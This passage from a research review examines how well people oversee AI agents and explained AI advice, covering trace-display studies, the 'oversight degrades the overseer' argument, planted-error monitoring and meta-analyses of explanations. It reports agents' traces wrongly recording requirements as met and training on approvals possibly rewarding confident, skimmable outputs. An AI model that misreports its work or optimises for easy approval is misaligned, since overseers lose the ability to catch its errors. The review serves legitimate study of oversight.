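The researchers report these differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average. The standard deviation of the time taken to reject a wrong result is about 62 seconds, so the gap is (230 − 271)/62, or about −0.66. A correction for small samples, applied to the unrounded figures, gives the published −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Accuracy improved (g = 0.18), and confidence in wrong results that people had accepted rose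 (g = 0.85).

People caught exactly as many errors with the new display as before. The accuracy effect of 0.18 came entirely from their wrongly rejecting two fewer correct results. The time saving is also smaller than −0.65 suggests, because that figure covers only the 13 errors that people found with each display. Over all judgements, the new display saved about 12 seconds out of 233. With so few answers, the 95% confidence intervals for both speed and accuracy include zero. The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so that effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

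The marks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A loan officer who sees a tick beside "credit file belongs to applicant" has less reason to open the file than one who sees only pages of text. The same thing would probably happen if a second AI system wrote the summary and relied on the agent's account without checking it.

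Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, since someone who redoes the task hardly needs either. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Six formats for the same reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared formats for presenting language models' reasoning. Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, examined GPT-5's reasoning traces for short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, written in six formats. The researchers planted one error in each of 42 traces and left others correct. Participants either picked the step with an error, said there was none, or said they could not tell.

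| Format | Planted errors noticed | Right step picked | False alarms on correct traces | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then steps | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
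| Template from similar problems | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The second column counts everyone except those who said the trace had no errors, and the third covers only those who picked a step. The other five votes were for "no difference".

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller questions but check better with plain text. The counts only partly support this. People noticed between 92% and 96% of the planted errors in every format, with plain text last by a trivial margin. Plain text was better for locating the error. Its readers picked the right step in 21 of 22 cases, compared with 12 of 21 for readers of plans, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Perhaps readers of plans blame the wrong step because the same claim can appear in two places. But smaller questions did almost as well as plain text, with 19 of 21. The false alarm rates (8% for plain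 text, 19% for plans and 21% for smaller questions) rest on only two cases against five, and plans won the vote for most helpful format by only 13 to 11.

Locating an error matters for oversight because an officer who knows only that something is wrong has to redo the whole application. It is less clear that these results apply to agents, because the traces averaged fewer than four steps and participants knew they were looking for planted mistakes, which about half of the traces contained. Under those conditions, people noticed more than 90% of the errors, whereas people who checked the web agent's long traces rejected 13 of 24 wrong results.

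In the same experiment, participants said they would be less inclined to verify the model's output before using it in a real decision when it included reasoning. On a scale from 1 (definitely would verify) to 5 (would not verify at all), direct answers scored 1.84, and the five fuller formats scored between 2.30 and 2.64. Participants also said they would rely most on plain text. That reliance may be justified, since plain text was easy to check, but the ratings are also consistent with visible reasoning persuading people that someone has already done the checking. Even a trace without visible errors may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

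### Choices the agent made unasked

Some of the trouble at the aquarium came from an unstated assumption. Tickets cost less for residents of Washington State, and nobody had told the agent where the family lived, so it assumed they lived elsewhere. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. The agent's answer was correct for a family from out of state. Better models will not remove this problem, because even a flawless agent has to fill gaps in its instructions, and stopping to ask about every gap would make it hardly worth using.

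A trace is a poor guide to such choices because it records only what the agent did, not what it could have done. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that adds the alternatives after the agent has finished. The test used data analysis, where experts often disagree about which factors to control for and which statistical model to use. One of its two questions was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and defensible choices lead to results that range from negative to positive.

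The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. For each of two questions, they gave an estimate, looked at analyses they believed an AI agent had produced, and gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had picked for its extreme result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid that marked the choices behind each.

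The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.6. Seeing the alternatives lowered this weight by 0.28 on average, so the same person would have ended at about 3. The standardised effect was −0.63, similar in size to the web agent's time saving but far better supported. People's final estimates were also closer to the median of all the analyses.

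Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the change as less overreliance, but none of the analyses was wrong, so nobody was following wrong advice. People became less attached to one defensible result among several. They did not become much less certain, since the range of values they considered plausible hardly widened, although the most important lesson of nine conflicting analyses is surely that the answer is uncertain.

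People took 138 seconds longer with the display. They rated the material 0.67 points more complex on a nine-point scale and its presentation 0.41 points harder to follow. Going from three analyses to nine appeared to add a little to both the benefit and the effort, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that either changed. If three analyses provide most of the benefit, there would be little need to show nine.

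Without help, few people thought of alternatives; only six named a specific different model or factor to control for when asked what they would try next. This undermines a common assumption behind traces, that a reader who sees what the agent chose will think of what else it might have chosen. A display showing "with the other file under this name: approve" would reveal the mix-up to the loan officer at once. But human experts had specified the analyses in this experiment, whereas an agent would have to identify for itself where it had made a choice and then find alternatives worth showing.

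Another approach is to show the choices while the agent is still working. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Most watched the agent at least some of the time but struggled to get anything from its trace. One said, "I don't know what it's doing." The researchers built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's window. It reads the trace, lists decisions the user's instructions did not cover, and suggests ideas to explore, but it cannot change the agent's work.

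Sixteen employees of a large technology company used agents with and without Sidecar, half to make short videos and half to build small web tools. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute. With Sidecar, people spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, down from 35%. While the agent was still running, six people noticed decisions they did not want, early enough to step in. The median rating of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

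Participants spent some of the extra effort thinking usefully about the task, and the rest working out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work, especially when it concerned something several steps ahead. One participant followed up a suggestion, found that the panel was already producing the next one, and described a "loop of thinking ahead". A designer with no programming background was asked about an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent. She would have preferred to know why the agent had chosen a particular font.

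The experiment did not measure whether the finished videos and tools were better, or how many unwanted decisions people missed. Many participants looked at the panel instead of the agent's code, so Sidecar might have made any decision it failed to list harder to spot. Because the panel mixed the agent's decisions with new ideas in roughly equal numbers, Pu and colleagues cannot say which caused more of the load.

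The extra time matters most to people who oversee many cases. Spending another 138 seconds on each of 30 applications would add 69 minutes to the loan officer's day. If the display appeared only for the three applications in which a different choice would change the decision, it would add about seven minutes. The bank could have the agent work through both credit files in the background and alert the officer only when the outcomes differ. The officer would then have much less to read, though the agent would need more computing.

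### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents, as companies now design and deploy them, make people worse at oversight, or in their words that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue a goal while also approving the agent's actions, judging its accuracy and foreseeing possible harm. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. When requests for approval are frequent, people learn to click without reading, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill needed to judge it.

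They add that the damage could compound. Developers often train language models on people's reactions and judge agents by signals such as how often users approve. If tired overseers approve whatever looks smooth, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next round of oversight worse.

The web-agent studies support the claim that current designs make oversight hard. Their participants used agents at work and knew they were being tested, but still accepted nearly half of the wrong results. The studies also show why approvals are a doubtful training signal. People using the new display accepted 35 results, 11 of which were wrong. That share is high because half of all the results were wrong by design. If an agent were right 95% of the time and overseers caught errors at the same rate as these participants, only about 2% of approved results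 would be wrong. But training on those approvals would still reward almost half of the agent's errors, and overseers would have approved those errors more confidently than if they had read the ordinary trace.

There is much less evidence that overseers get worse over time. Each of these experiments lasted about an hour, too short to show whether skills fade. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' own accounts of losing touch with code that agents wrote, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether overseers catch fewer errors after several months. The doctors who classified heart sounds with a failing AI kept their unaided accuracy throughout the session. There is somewhat better evidence that fatigue affects oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners,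 reports that how closely practitioners monitor agents depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. But someone who monitors less when tired may still be able to monitor well the next morning, so fatigue needs a different remedy from lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better traces and explanations are part of the solution, but point out that explanations use the same attention that agents exhaust and can make people trust a system too much. The redesigned web-agent display, for example, made people faster and more confident but no better at catching errors. Some evidence counts against their view, though. In the convoy simulator, seeing an agent's reasons made people less complacent. Seeing alternatives made people rely less on a single result, and Sidecar kept people on the task when they would otherwise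 have drifted away from it. Alternatives and Sidecar both worked by making people think harder, so it is unclear whether anyone would tolerate them for eight hours a day.

Two other objections are that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. The paper answers the first by pointing out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them. This distinction is fair, but it does not show how people will adapt. Experience might teach them where a particular agent tends to fail, or only that it usually succeeds. The second objection overlooks gaps in instructions. Even a well-aligned loan agent cannot tell which of two people with similar names has applied if the application does not make this clear.

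Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Overseers could record their own view before they see the agent's, review related actions in batches, take breaks, rotate between jobs, and regularly do the work without AI. Organisations could limit what an agent may do without approval, and stop rewarding overseers for the number of cases they clear. Most of these remedies are sensible, but few have been tested on people who supervise agents, and some involve trade-offs. For example, reviewing actions in batches reduces interruptions but gives overseers longer records to read.

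Their most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. This measures oversight directly, and could settle whether overseers' performance declines over months. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to judge staff. A reliable test also needs many planted errors. Suppose a bank retrains any officer who misses at least four out of ten. An officer who normally catches 80% of errors would fail this test 12% of the time by chance, and one who catches only half would pass it 17% of the time. With 40 planted errors and up to 13 misses allowed, both risks fall to about 2%. At nearly four minutes per check, the average in the last of the web-agent studies, those 40 checks would take each officer about two and a half hours.

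## What pooled analyses show

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest effect, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into a single estimate. Researchers convert each result into an effect size such as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Using a common scale lets them pool a study of loan decisions with a study of X-rays, but the meaning of the average depends on which groups they compare.

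### Three possible comparisons

In the first example, the loan officer made 780 correct decisions out of 1,000 with unexplained advice and 790 with explained advice, while the system alone would have made 800. Suppose the officer would have made 700 without any AI. The same explained advice then looks very different depending on the comparison:

| Explained advice compared with | Difference in correct decisions | What a reader might conclude |
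|---|---|---|
| The officer working alone | +90 | Explained AI helps a lot |
| Unexplained advice | +10 | Explanations help a little |
| The better of officer and system | −10 | The system should decide alone |

Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. The first mixes it with the effect of receiving advice at all, and the third tests for complementary performance.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran an experiment that allows the first two comparisons. People predicted either a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. They worked alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and a rule that explained each one. There were 50 people in each group:

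| Average accuracy | Alone | AI's prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

On the income task, people with explained AI scored 9 points higher than people working alone, but 6 of those points came from the AI's prediction alone. On the reoffending task, people did worse with explanations than without them. Alufaisan and colleagues suspected information overload, but they did not vary the length of the explanations to test this.

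Reviews that only count how many studies were positive can hide what those studies compared. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 23 of 34 studies (68%) as finding that explainable AI improved diagnostic performance. Most of the 34 compared results before and after clinicians received help, or used similar measures. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that included explanations, but this does not show how much of the increase came from the explanations.

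### The gain from adding explanations

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to separate the effect of explanations from the effect of AI assistance, based on the only nine suitable articles found. People did clearly better with explained AI than alone (g = 0.59), but adding explanations to an AI's predictions made no significant difference (g = 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30).

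They also found that explained AI helped much more with text (g = 0.72) than with tables of data (g = 0.01), again compared with people working alone. The kind of task may explain this difference better than the format of the data. Seven of the eight results for tables came from predictions about criminal defendants, whose behaviour may be hard to predict from a file by any method. The eighth came from Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, where the effect was 0.78. The low average for tables may therefore not apply to lending, which relies heavily on them.

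*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles. It included only tasks in which people chose between set options and researchers scored each choice as right or wrong.

| Explained AI compared with | Participants | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

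I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 86%, so the studies did not all measure the same underlying effect.

Translating these effects into correct decisions requires knowing how much individual scores vary. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare explained with unexplained AI, the standard deviation was roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. If it is 10 points for a bank's loan officers, an effect of 0.52 means 5.2 points, or 52 more correct decisions per 1,000 applications. An effect of 0.09 means only nine more, with a plausible range of one to 16. At this smaller effect, a randomly chosen officer with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen officer without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

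Even this small gain may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems included unclear methods of assigning people to groups and the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. For explained compared with unexplained AI, studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains:

| Risk of bias | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
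|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Without the studies at high risk of bias, the overall effect falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15). Despite the loss of significance, the two estimates are almost the same, and both are small. High-risk studies tended to report larger gains, but there were only four of them, so the size of this trend is uncertain. When Haag compared explained AI with no support, the low-risk studies reported the larger gains instead.

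The type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, and these differences could easily be due to chance (p = .49). The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could still moderately help or harm performance, and the evidence is too weak to support Haag's conclusion that type has no systematic effect. Haag also suggests, more convincingly, based on cognitive fit theory, that a type of explanation that suits one task may not suit another, so its average effect is a poor guide to how well it works on either.

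The two meta-analyses also define the baseline differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure as an explanation, while Haag counted predictions with a confidence figure as AI without explanations. Since confidence figures can themselves help people decide when to follow advice, explanations are compared against a somewhat stronger baseline in Haag's analysis.

### Beating the better of person and AI

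*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Explanations made no significant difference to either result:

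| Hedges' g | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.21 | −0.25 |

Haag's comparison is better evidence about the effect of explanations because it is between groups in the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and the two sets may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

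The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered far more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

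In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger analysis of experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the results, producing 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35).

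This time, however, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = .002). Language models may explain themselves more usefully than earlier systems did. But this again compares different experiments, and the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. People also gained more when the AI was stronger than they were, so an explanation that only persuaded them to follow a strong AI more often would also produce larger gains.

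### Feedback and learning

People can't learn which explanations to trust if they never find out whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they worked.

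When the AI gave explanations, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone if people received this feedback (g = 0.30), and to do worse if they did not (g = −0.31). The interval for the first estimate includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48), so feedback may not be enough for the pair to outperform the better one alone. There is stronger evidence that results were better with feedback than without it (estimated probability 97%). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

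Feedback could plausibly matter, because a loan officer who learns that the system was wrong about an applicant can look back at the explanation and notice what a misleading one looks like. But of the ten papers that Berger and colleagues list as having feedback, only four tested explanations. One of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, and every group with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, with or without explanations. The positive average may therefore be due as much to the choice of tasks as to feedback. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues checked other study characteristics one at a time, but four papers are too few to separate these causes. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that varied only feedback.

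Lending is also a poor setting for this kind of learning. A borrower may take years to default, and the bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Planted errors could provide faster feedback, because the bank could tell officers immediately which ones they had missed.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Suppose researchers test the same kind of explanation on two lending tasks, with 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

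| Task | Without explanations | With explanations | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking debts against documents | 70% | 75% | +0.5 |
| Judging an irregular income | 70% | 65% | −0.5 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A bank should show explanations for the first task and remove them from the second, but if it read only the last row, it would conclude that they make no difference. I² would be about 96% here, which shows that the effect differs between tasks but not how. The average also depends on how often researchers study each task. With three experiments on debts for every one on irregular incomes, it would be +0.25, even though the effect on each task would be the same.

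Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment shows a similar split in real data. Compared with unexplained predictions, explanations had an effect of +0.28 on the income task and −0.55 on the reoffending task, although only the second was statistically significant. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for their whole sample, which means the true effect in a new study is likely to fall in that range. With a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations in a new setting could lower accuracy by about 6 points or raise it by about 7. For a bank planning its own system, that range matters more than the average of 0.07.

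Large effects in opposite directions may be uncommon. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average hardly changed. Most of the remaining experiments were consistent with a small gain. The five unusual results still deserve closer study because they could show designers where explanations help or harm most.

Meta-analyses can examine only what the original studies varied and reported. Haag could not analyse the AI's accuracy, the validity of the explanations or people's knowledge of AI, because too few studies reported them or the studies were too alike. None of these meta-analyses tested explanation length or time pressure, so they cannot show when explanations cause information overload. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues compared experts with non-experts and found no significant difference, but this division is a crude measure of what a person knows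 about a particular task.

The settings were also narrow. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online experiments in which people did one task at a time. The median number of decisions was 30, and about 90% of the results came from single sessions. Haag's analysis included only studies that tested feature attributions, examples or counterfactual explanations, so it would leave out a study that tested only written rationales or the traces of AI agents. These averages are therefore weak evidence about an overseer who reads rationales or traces all day.

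### Accuracy without error recovery

Most of these results measure overall accuracy, which combines following right advice with correcting wrong advice. In the loan officer's case, explanations raised accuracy by one percentage point while halving the number of AI errors the officer caught. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, a meta-analyst would record this as an effect of +0.1, almost exactly Haag's average. The small average gain is therefore compatible with better, unchanged or much worse oversight.

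Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations in their used-car experiment raised their measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they found no evidence that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the AI depended on whether the AI was right (p = .387). Because the AI was right 75% of the time, people could raise the score just by agreeing with it more often.

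Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI is and how much people trust it. A correlation cannot be compared directly with Hedges' g, but we would expect more trust with little gain in accuracy if explanations often persuade people without helping them check the AI's decisions.

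To find out, researchers would need to report how often people followed right advice and how often they corrected wrong advice, so that later meta-analyses could pool the two separately. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend measures that weight errors by how serious they are, since a rare mistake in a diagnosis or a bail decision can do great harm. By such a measure, the loan officer's explanations could count as harmful even though they raised accuracy.
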